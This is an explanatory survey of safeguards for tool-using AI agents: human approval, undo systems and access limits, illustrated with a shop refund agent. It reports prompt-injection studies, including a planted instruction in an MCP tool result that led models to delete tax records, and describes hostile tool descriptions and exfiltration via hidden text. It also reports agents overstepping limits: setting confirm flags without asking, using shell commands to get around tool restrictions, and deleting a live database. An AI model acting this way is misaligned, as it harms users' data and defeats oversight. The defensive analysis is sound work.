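Yao, Yang and colleagues measured what happens once a model has accepted a planted instruction in *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026). (This is a different Yao from the one behind τ-bench.) They built a small MCP server with two tools, one to list notes and one to delete them. The user asked the model to show the notes and then remove the one called "old draft". The listing tool returned the notes with an added instruction to delete a second note, which held tax records. The researchers presented this instruction in four ways: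 as a note from the owner, as a standard AgentDojo message, as a housekeeping rule and as an error.

One version of the server labelled the deletion tool as destructive but carried out any deletion the model requested. Another refused to delete anything unless the call included the argument `confirm=true`, which the planted text mentioned in half of the runs on that server. The team tested five low-cost models through four software toolkits for building agents, with 80 runs per model in each condition and one planted instruction per run. The table counts planted deletions.

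| Model | Label only | Flag, not mentioned in planted text | Flag, mentioned | Total of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs, and DeepSeek never attempted it. The choice of toolkit made little difference, with each accounting for between 105 and 126 of these deletions. The rate of about half is not an estimate for the leading models. The planted request and the user's own were also both to delete a note from the same list, which probably made the planted one easier to accept.

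On the server with only a label, models attempted the planted deletion 180 times. Every attempt succeeded, because nothing between the model and the notes could block it. The label had no effect. The tax records survived only when the model didn't try to delete them. Among the four models that ever tried, the number of attempts ranged from 8 to 80 in 80 runs. A business that runs its agent this way could lose most of its protection just by switching to a cheaper model.

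The confirmation flag stopped some deletions, but models often set it themselves. When the planted text did not mention the flag, models still completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions, because the tool's description and the server's refusal both named it. They completed 172 of 175 when the text did mention it. An attacker who knows the tool can therefore remove most of the protection by mentioning the flag.

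The `confirm` flag is supposed to record that a person agreed, but the model writes the arguments and can set the flag without asking anyone. DeepSeek resisted every planted instruction, but when the user asked it to delete a note, it set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without checking with the user. If the shop added a `customer_confirmed` argument to `issue_refund`, the model would very likely set that without checking with the customer.

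A dialog in the host is different because the model cannot answer it. In separate runs without planted text, the coding tools Crush and Codex CLI asked the user for approval before sending the call to the server, and cancelling prevented the deletion. With no user present, Codex CLI refused the call. The next section covers the same paper's survey of how many products ask by default.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

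An operator can also limit what a fooled model can do. Willison's rule is that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A thief needs the untrusted content to plant the instruction, the access to get the data and the outgoing channel to receive it. If any one is missing, the thief can't use planted text to steal data, however persuasive the text is.

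The channel through which data leaves is easy to overlook, because it can be any tool that requests a web address, loads an image or offers the user a link. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, a programming guide on a web page contained instructions in type one pixel high. Google's Antigravity coding tool read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's files, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

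The refund agent breaks the rule because it can look up names and addresses, reads whatever customers write to it, and can use send_email to reach any address. Taking away its access to private data would make it useless, since it has to look up an order to refund it.

The shop could remove the untrusted text, but this would make the agent less useful. If look_up_order stopped returning saved messages, the attack on order A-1042 would fail, but the agent would also miss genuine earlier complaints. The live chat would still be untrusted, but the shop could replace it with a form where customers choose an order and a reason from lists, and send everyone whose problem isn't listed to a clerk.

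Free use of email is the easiest part to give up. A narrower tool could send one of a few fixed messages to an address that ordinary code takes from the order. The agent could then no longer write to a courier about a lost parcel or answer an unusual question by email. If a tenth of conversations need such an email, a clerk has to finish them, which might cancel much of the saving from using an agent.

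Even then, data can still leak. If edit_record can change the email address on an order, an attacker can use planted text to make the agent change it first, so that the fixed message goes to the attacker. The agent can also reveal data in its replies to whoever is in the chat. To prevent this, code outside the model has to restrict lookups to the signed-in customer's own orders.

A less restrictive option is to keep the outgoing channel and have a person approve what goes through it. ChatGPT has such a safeguard, called Safe Url, according to Blockchain News. When it detects that the agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, it shows the user what would be sent and blocks the transfer unless the user confirms. The refund agent should ask a clerk or the customer whose data it is, because an attacker in the chat would approve the transfer.

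Willison wrote the rule in June 2025 and called catching 95% of attacks a failing grade by the standards of web security. The best models now resist far more than 95% of single attempts on Gray Swan's list. That makes the combination less dangerous, and a shop whose agent sees only order numbers and prices might reasonably accept it. The rule still seems worth following when the agent sees names and home addresses, because attackers can try again and the emails can't be recalled.

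The rule also protects only against theft. In the note-deleting experiment, the server had no tool for sending anything out, and agents still destroyed the tax records. A refund agent without email could still follow a planted request to issue a refund. To guard against that, the shop needs a refund limit enforced in code and narrow credentials, which a later section covers.

### Hostile tool descriptions and servers

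The attacker can also be the one running the server. Suppose the shop connects a courier's MCP server so that its agent can track parcels. The server supplies the description of its own tool, and the host adds this to the model's input before any customer writes a message. An attacker running the server could write in the description that tracking requires the buyer's full name, address and order history. The model would include these in the tool call's arguments, and the host would send them to the attacker. Removing send_email would not prevent this, because every call to a server sends it data.

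The model reads all the descriptions together, so the courier's text could also influence how it uses the shop's payment tool. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can secure a combination that someone else put together.

Little evidence exists on how often hostile tool descriptions work. Lateos' *GPT-5 Nano Vulnerability test results you should know before deploying* (2026) covers 201 cases across 21 types of attack. GPT-5 Nano strongly resisted simple attacks but was susceptible to poisoned MCP tool descriptions. The test shows that the attack can work, but one small model and about ten cases of each type are too few to estimate a rate. Yao and colleagues assumed an honest server, so their results don't cover hostile descriptions.

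Approving calls before they run gives only partial protection here. A clerk might refuse a tracking call that contains a customer's home address, but cannot see what the server does with an innocent-looking order number. The server can return a false delivery status, and if it asks the user for confirmation, it can ignore the answer. It can also change its tool description after the shop has reviewed it.

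The shop therefore has to decide whether it trusts the server's operator before connecting. It should keep a copy of the descriptions it reviewed and have the host block the server if its descriptions change. If the shop uses only one courier, writing its own small tracking tool might be safer. The tool would send the courier's API an order number and accept back only a date and a status from a fixed list.

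## Deciding which calls a person must approve

A clerk who could refuse a call before it ran might have stopped many of the accidents and attacks described so far. But an agent that waits for a clerk at every step saves the shop little work, so someone has to choose which calls need approval. The best data on how people make that choice comes from users of Claude Code.

### What users do in practice

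Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines Claude Code sessions and, separately, 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

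Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the numbers. Users who review each call have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse it at the prompt. Experienced users probably also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. The interruptions suggest that users pay some attention, but they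 don't show how many harmful calls users would catch.

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

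These figures cover one provider's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When they checked its labelling elsewhere, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Being involved is also a much weaker condition than approving the specific call.

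The 0.8% figure is a poor guide for a shop because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times without sending anyone a message. The refund agent, by contrast, sends an email in almost every conversation.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after seeing enough prompts. The fatigue may be real, but the 93% alone does not prove carelessness. If 95% of an agent's proposed calls are fine, a perfectly careful user will accept 95% of them. Judging how careful users are requires knowing how often they accept calls they should refuse.

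In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
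|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| All of that, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

If only one request in 100 were unsafe, people who behaved as in the first row would accept 91.3% of all requests. If they instead refused every unsafe request and treated the legitimate ones the same way, they would accept 90.8%. The overall acceptance rate is therefore nearly the same for a reviewer who accepts more than half of the unsafe requests and one who accepts none.

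Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier. The refund agent's clerk has the same difficulty with a second £40 refund on order A-1042, which looks exactly like the first.

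Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis.

The study probably understates what a tired clerk would miss. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and every second request was bad, which would keep most people suspicious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews what happens over longer periods. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and someone who only approves steps loses track of what the system is doing. The paper connects this loss to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne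 Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it needs help.

Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from developers' own accounts, and it does not show how fast a clerk's attention declines. The shop could measure this by occasionally putting a refund it knows to be wrong in the clerk's queue, setting the host to discard it whatever the clerk decides, and counting how many of these refunds the clerk approves. If the clerk catches nine in ten in the morning and six in ten by late afternoon, shorter shifts would help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend rotating reviewers.

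Prompts can also fail because users switch them off or cannot understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the call was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). Because these reports cover only failures, they do not show how often approval works.

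*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that a prompt containing only "Allow this action?" doesn't give the user enough information to decide. Showing the raw command helps only technical users. A shop clerk approving a refund would need a prompt in ordinary words that also lists any earlier refunds.

### What products ask by default

Many agents never show an approval prompt. Yao and colleagues, who ran the note-deleting experiment in the previous section, also read the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent toolkits to see what happens by default when a model calls an MCP tool. Thirty-two have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. Seven products require approval for ordinary calls, and the other two use the tool's labels or a second model to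 decide.

Twelve of the 16 toolkits have an approval option or a place to add one. But with the default settings, the refund agent would issue refunds without asking anybody, whichever toolkit it was built with.

The server behind a tool could request confirmation instead, but it rarely does. From a sample of the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82% to 95%). They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. One server that can delete an entire database asks the user first if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds without confirmation. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned its confirmation off by default because they expected hosts to ask.

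The team then paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, neither the application nor the server enforced human approval by default. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, reduced this to 47.5%. These percentages are shares of software pairings, so an obscure application counts as much as a popular one, and users may have changed the default settings. They therefore don't contradict Anthropic's 73%, which is based on actual calls and includes any kind of human involvement.

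If every application asked for approval by default before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Most of the remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their developers labelled as safe. If every application instead relayed the servers' questions to the user, the share would fall only to 56.7%.

The stricter default would also produce more needless prompts. The team's screening program flagged some tools as destructive that turned out not to be. Users currently get a prompt in 32.5% of pairs with such a tool, and under the stricter default they would get one in 82.6%. People who see many needless prompts are more likely to turn approval off, so the stricter default could eventually lose some of the protection it adds. A shop with four tools can avoid this problem by classifying each one by hand, but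 that is hard to do for a coding assistant connected to dozens of servers.

### How many calls a clerk can review

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one. Reviewing every call would take about 28 hours, a full day's work for three or four people. If only 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, reviewing just those 80 would take about 13 minutes.

Ten seconds per call is optimistic, since the volunteers in the approval study took 16.3 seconds with the least informative prompt and 33.2 seconds with the interface on which they did best. At 33.2 seconds per call, reviewing 80 calls takes 44 minutes and reviewing all 10,000 takes 92 hours.

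The refund agent also has a much higher share of irreversible calls. If 2,000 of its 10,000 calls are refunds and another 2,000 are emails, a clerk needs 11 hours to check them all at ten seconds each. The shop can cut this time by switching to the fixed emails suggested in the previous section and sending them without approval. If it then requires approval only for refunds over £50, and there are 200 of these a day, the clerk needs about half an hour at ten seconds each, or just under two hours at 33.2 seconds.

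Operators of coding agents can reduce the number of approval prompts by letting commands run in a sandbox without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code. "Always allow" buttons also reduce prompts, but each click permanently adds to what the agent can do without a person checking.

To decide where a clerk's time is worth paying for, the shop can estimate the expected loss for each type of call:

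expected loss = calls × error rate × share missed × cost per error

The share missed is the fraction of wrong calls that the reviewer lets through, and it is 100% when nobody reviews them. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, the 200 large ones average £100, the other 1,800 average £15, and a clerk costs £15 an hour. With the miss rates and times from Hossain and colleagues, the daily costs are:

| Approval | Large refunds: loss | Large refunds: clerk | Large refunds: total | Small refunds: loss | Small refunds: clerk | Small refunds: total |
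|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £200 | £0 | £200 | £270 | £0 | £270 |
| Short description | £110 | £14 | £124 | £149 | £122 | £271 |
| Facts arranged around the consequence | £48 | £28 | £76 | £65 | £249 | £314 |

Requiring a clerk's approval cuts the cost of large refunds by more than half if the clerk gets good information. For small refunds, approval saves nothing, and the more careful kind of review costs more than the errors it prevents.

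The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good calls. With the best interface, volunteers refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the clerk would turn down about 28 proper refunds a day to stop one or two wrongful ones. If each wrongly refused refund took £5 of staff time to sort out, the added £140 a day would wipe out the saving. A real clerk would probably refuse fewer proper refunds, since most requests would be genuine, but might also miss more bad ones. The shop could reduce the cost by letting the clerk ask the customer a question before deciding.

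Where paying a person to approve calls costs too much, another model can do it. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and let through 17% of 52 real calls in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Because the second figure is based on only 52 calls, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic does not recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

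### Calls that nobody thought to list

The calculation covers only the types of call the shop has thought of. At PocketOS, nobody would have listed deleting the live database, because the agent had no tool for it.

Even for a disaster the shop can imagine, the formula may give no useful answer. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, and one kind of call could destroy records worth £500,000. If one call in ten million does this, the expected loss is £500 a day, more than the shop would lose on all its refunds without review. If the rate is one in a billion, the expected loss is only £5 a day, but the shop can't afford enough trials to distinguish the two rates.

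The safer way to handle unforeseen calls is to block any call that is not on a permitted list, or require a person to approve it. This is easy for the refund agent, because the host can accept four tools, with limits on their arguments, and reject everything else.

Deciding which calls a person must approve is much harder with a coding agent, because one shell tool can do almost anything. In 77 of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, agents could use shell commands to get around restrictions on their other tools. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool could use `rm`, the shell's delete command. Even if `rm` were blocked, the agent could delete the file with a line of Python.

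A familiar command can also have unexpected effects, like the database comparison that wiped live data. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program, on a project with a malicious component that reads the user's login key during the build. Approving individual commands is therefore weak protection for an agent with a shell, and limiting what the agent can access matters more.

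Reviewing only irreversible calls has a similar weakness. In the invoice example, copying the rows into a file was reversible, so a clerk who checked only irreversible calls would not see the copying, only the later request to send the file. The 13-minute review works only if the clerk also sees the relevant earlier steps, and a person or program has to select those from the other 9,920 calls.

### The dispute over full autonomy

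Some researchers think certain agents are unacceptable no matter how much approval is required. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They place AI systems on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it picks a tool and its arguments, and at the fourth, it also decides how long to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

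The paper argues that people give up more control at each level of autonomy, which increases the risks. At a low level, an inaccurate model may only pick the wrong tool, but in a long task its errors compound, and at the highest level no preset limits constrain where they lead. Users who trust the system too much make this worse. The paper accepts that more autonomous agents are also more helpful, and favours semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

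The refund agent would be on the fourth level even if no clerk checked its work, because people decided which functions it has. The objection therefore doesn't apply to all unattended API calls. The PocketOS agent was closer to the top level because it wrote its own request to an API that nobody had given it as a tool. Many coding agents are between the two, depending on how strictly a sandbox limits the code they run.

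The accidents covered earlier are consistent with the argument, since most of the worst involved agents with a shell or open internet access. But the 2025 paper analyses possible benefits and harms without measuring accident rates, and those rates cannot be calculated from lists of incidents. Anthropic's data shows that few uses combine high risk with high autonomy, but it does not record which uses ended badly. Following the recommendation would also be disruptive now, because millions of people use coding agents that write and run their own commands.

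Mitchell and Ghosh's 2026 paper with Passi casts doubt on human control as the alternative to full autonomy. If overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at overseeing it, a semi-autonomous system with a bored approver may be little safer than an autonomous one. The paper recommends that developers design agents around what an overseer can follow, with pauses at important points.

Anthropic argues that oversight can be effective without a person approving every action, as long as someone can intervene when it matters. It advises policymakers not to require approval for each one, which it expects would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence supports this part of its case. Few businesses could pay for 28 hours of review a day, and in the approval study people who saw only a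 short description missed more than half of the unsafe requests.

There is much weaker evidence that intervening is an adequate substitute for approving calls in advance. Experienced users interrupt more, but nobody has shown that they interrupt in time. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. Anthropic also concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. An email sent to the wrong customer doesn't go through a stage like that.

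Anthropic also relies on agents to ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The small models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained to ask before a payment often failed to do so in an unfamiliar shop. An agent's questions are a useful extra, but the shop should not depend on them for refunds.

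The remaining option is to require approval only when the stakes are high. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agent CUGA does this. The agent writes code to carry out a task, and before the code runs, a program scans it for tools on a sensitive list, such as those that write to a database. If the program finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves. In the team's demonstration, a filter blocks a request to delete every customer contact. When an attacker rewords the request and gets past the filter, the agent writes code to delete a database, and the approval step catches it.

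CUGA's full set of rules raised the share of tasks completed by 15 to 38 percentage points on two business benchmarks, depending on the model, but this is little evidence that requiring human approval helps. Shlomov and colleagues attributed the gains to instructions for declining unsupported requests, warnings about unreliable tools and step-by-step guides. They did not measure how many harmful calls a person stopped.

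The case for approval at high stakes depends more on the other data. Limiting review to a few important calls makes it practical, because the reviewer can spend half a minute on each with the relevant history. Reviewers working that way missed about a quarter of errors, instead of more than half. Anthropic's advice to keep careful human review for high-stakes systems is close to this position, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Missing a quarter of errors is still a lot, so a large refund should have another safeguard besides a clerk's approval. The list of sensitive calls also has to be complete, which is realistic for a shop with four tools but doubtful for an agent with a shell.

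### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has its own rule on human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

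- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule.

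None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III uses include recruitment, creditworthiness, education and critical infrastructure, and the Annex I products include medical devices, toys and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

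A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk under either list. That could change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, since this can involve judging their creditworthiness. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk.

Of the items in the article, a stop button would help the shop least, because API calls finish so quickly. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is also limited. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the approval study, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the interface showed them what they needed to know, which supports that criticism.

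## Undoing calls and limiting what they can reach

Even careful approval misses some bad calls. A different approach is to let an agent's calls run, judge the results and reverse whatever went wrong. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind Gorilla, presents the first full argument for this approach and describes a program, GoEX, that implements it.

### Why results can be easier to judge

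Patil and colleagues start from the premise that code is hard to read. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not understand the script it proposes, but can look in the folder afterwards to see what the script did. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe.

They also accept that it doesn't always work. For an audit report, they say, checking the process might be better, presumably because a wrong total looks much like a right one. Some calls also can't be undone, such as sending an email once a short time has passed. For these they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the worst the agent can do to something the user would accept. A user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not want an agent to have access to their bank account.

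The argument is weaker for the refund agent than for a coding agent. A refund call has three short parameters, so a clerk can read it as easily as the entry it leaves in the payment log. Moving money is also the agent's main job, so the shop can't block its access to payments.

### How GoEX reverses a call

For calls to web APIs, GoEX pairs each action with an undo call. It first looks for the pair in a table. If the pair isn't there, GoEX prompts the model to write the undo call and later records whether it worked, so that the model can be wrong "at most once" about each API. Developers can also fill in the table and restrict the model to the actions in it. The name of a call may not be enough to identify its undo call. For example, a function that deletes Slack messages might take the number of messages as an argument, and the wrong number would delete other people's messages.

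GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. The model can write a reverse operation, such as an update that puts the old address back. Or GoEX can open a transaction, a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all, and hold it open until the user commits the changes or rolls them back. The database guarantees that the rollback will work, but other users may have to wait until the transaction ends. A reverse operation avoids that wait, but the database doesn't guarantee that it will restore the original data.

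GoEX undoes changes to files in much the same way, using Git instead of a transaction. Git only tracks the folder where it was set up, so GoEX confines the agent to that folder.

GoEX can test a reverse operation before relying on it. It runs the action and then the reverse operation in a container, an isolated environment, and compares the result with the original state. For files, it uses a copy of the folder. Copying a whole database would take too many resources, so the model writes a small imitation of it.

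GoEX also keeps credentials from the model. It stores the user's keys on the user's device, can put a dummy key in the prompt, and fetches only the keys for the service named in the request. Patil and colleagues describe and argue for GoEX's design but report no measurements of it, so the paper gives no evidence that people catch more errors with GoEX.

### What the refund agent can take back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible for the call must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper classes a call as compensable if a further action can get close enough to the earlier state at a known cost.

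| Bad call | True inverse | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit_record saves the wrong address | Restore the saved address, if no parcel has left | Ask the courier to redirect the parcel | A late or lost delivery |
| issue_refund sends £400 instead of £40 | None once the money arrives | Ask the customer to return £360, or charge the card again if the customer agrees | A loss of £360 |
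| send_email gives the wrong delivery date | None | Send a second email with the right date | A customer who stayed at home for nothing |
| send_email gives a stranger the buyer's address | None | None | A stranger who knows where the buyer lives |

A compensating action offsets one change with another, but it cannot offset a disclosure. Even if the shop asks the stranger to delete the email and warns the buyer, it cannot find out whether the stranger kept a copy. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of an undo, but that does not reverse the disclosure if somebody has already read the message. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete it later.

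Few calls seem to have a true inverse. Of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi classified from 20 MCP servers, 203 change something. They labelled only 31 of these as fully restorable and 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts, written with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools that included all 31, also with AI help. He agreed with the draft label for 75 and chose a more severe class for 67. He rated only two of the 148 as fully restorable.

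Nobody can take back leaked data, so the check has to come before the data leaves. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that applies once an agent has read data. It requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular call. Their rule would have paused all 29 of those calls. A rule that pauses every write would have paused 18, because the other 11 attacks involved fetching a web page, which doesn't count as a write. Their rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs.

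### Where undo fails

In GoEX, the same fallible model can write the action, the undo and the test. Suppose the refund agent overwrites an address without reading the old one. The model then doesn't know what to restore, so its undo call may contain an invented address. The test could miss this because the model also makes up the imitation database. Even if the agent is wrong at most once, that error could lose a customer's records.

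Ordinary code can do this more reliably by saving the old address before each edit. Waghmare and Sufi treat an edit as restorable only after the host confirms it has a saved copy. If saving fails, they treat the edit as irreversible and hold it back.

Standard undo commands can also fail. Waghmare and Sufi changed a database through an MCP tool and then sent a rollback command, which did nothing because the tool had already committed the change. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, tried to reverse failed agent runs with Git. Git's restore and reset commands typically left 73 differences behind, because they don't affect files that Git isn't tracking. Also deleting the untracked files fixed 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored a change to file permissions.

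GoEX's access check is also crude. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request, so a customer who writes "I've been slack about returning this kettle" could give the model access to Slack. A match gives access to the whole service, so the model can send messages even when the user only wanted to read one. The model never sees a Slack key, but GoEX puts the key file in the container where the model's code runs, so the code could read it.

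The check's one advantage is that text planted in a web page or an order can't unlock anything, because GoEX searches only the user's request. But at the shop the user is a customer, who may be the attacker. Patil and colleagues let developers replace the word match with their own rule, and the shop should use a fixed list of permissions that no message can change.

#### Changes made after the bad call

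Other people may build on a bad change before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent editing a file, a colleague editing it afterwards, and someone then undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in the four cases where the two had changed different paragraphs. In the other four, both had changed the same line, and the merge left the conflict for a person to resolve.

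In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state, so it would have passed a test like GoEX's, which compares the result with the starting point. The refund agent's undo should therefore restore only the address field, and only if the field still contains what the agent wrote. If a clerk has since corrected it, the undo should change nothing and alert the clerk.

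Damage is even harder to undo when people notice it late. Patil and colleagues list delayed feedback among the main problems with autonomous agents, but their undo methods don't solve it. The shop can't hold a database transaction open until the evening review, because other staff need the same records. If it commits after each conversation, it loses the guaranteed rollback. A saved copy of the old address lasts longer, but it doesn't help once the parcel has left. If the courier collects at four o'clock, a clerk should review address changes by three.

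#### Calls that may or may not have happened

To undo or repeat a call safely, an agent has to know whether the call took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks in which a service carried out a change but its confirmation never arrived. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was missing and the host simply retried the call, the model recovered in 21% of the trials of tasks it had shown it could do. It duplicated a change in 66% of all trials.

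The remedy was a unique reference that lets the service ignore a repeated request, as an earlier section recommended for refunds. When every service supported this, Gemini and another commercial model recovered in 97% of such trials and duplicated nothing. The service itself has to support the reference, and only three of the 12 tasks originally used one that did.

When a fault struck partway through a change with several steps, retrying never worked, and checking the current state first worked only 26% of the time. A related fault occurs when the software running an agent loses its record of a call. Wang found that the agent always recovered from this if the tool had kept a record of the unfinished work that survived the loss, and never did otherwise.

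### Holding back what nobody can undo

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines undoing calls with delaying them. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because Atomix can cancel them. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If every step succeeds and all earlier work on the same bookings has finished, Atomix commits the transaction and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other bookings in reverse order.

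With this system, the refund agent could save a new address at once but leave the refund and the email in the queue until the end of the conversation. If the customer explained before then that they wanted a replacement, no money would have moved. But the customer waits longer, and the agent may say the refund has gone through when it is still in the queue.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which something went wrong after the agent had asked to send an email, such as a tool failing or a final check rejecting the task. The email should not have gone out in any of them.

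| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where nothing went wrong. Two older methods did equally well, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row matters most to the shop because it shows that the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

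In a second test, GPT-4.1 worked in a simulated shop where 30% of calls hit a fault. With Atomix, it finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restarting from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16, and the other methods reached two at most.

Atomix only prevents harm when something signals a problem before the commit. If the agent refunds the wrong customer and no step fails, Atomix releases the money unless the shop has added its own check. Outsiders can also see the reversible steps before Atomix cancels them, so a hotel might turn away another guest while it holds the booking. Atomix can't make two irreversible calls succeed or fail together, so the refund may go out even if the email then fails. It also can't control calls that bypass it, which is a serious gap for an agent with a shell.

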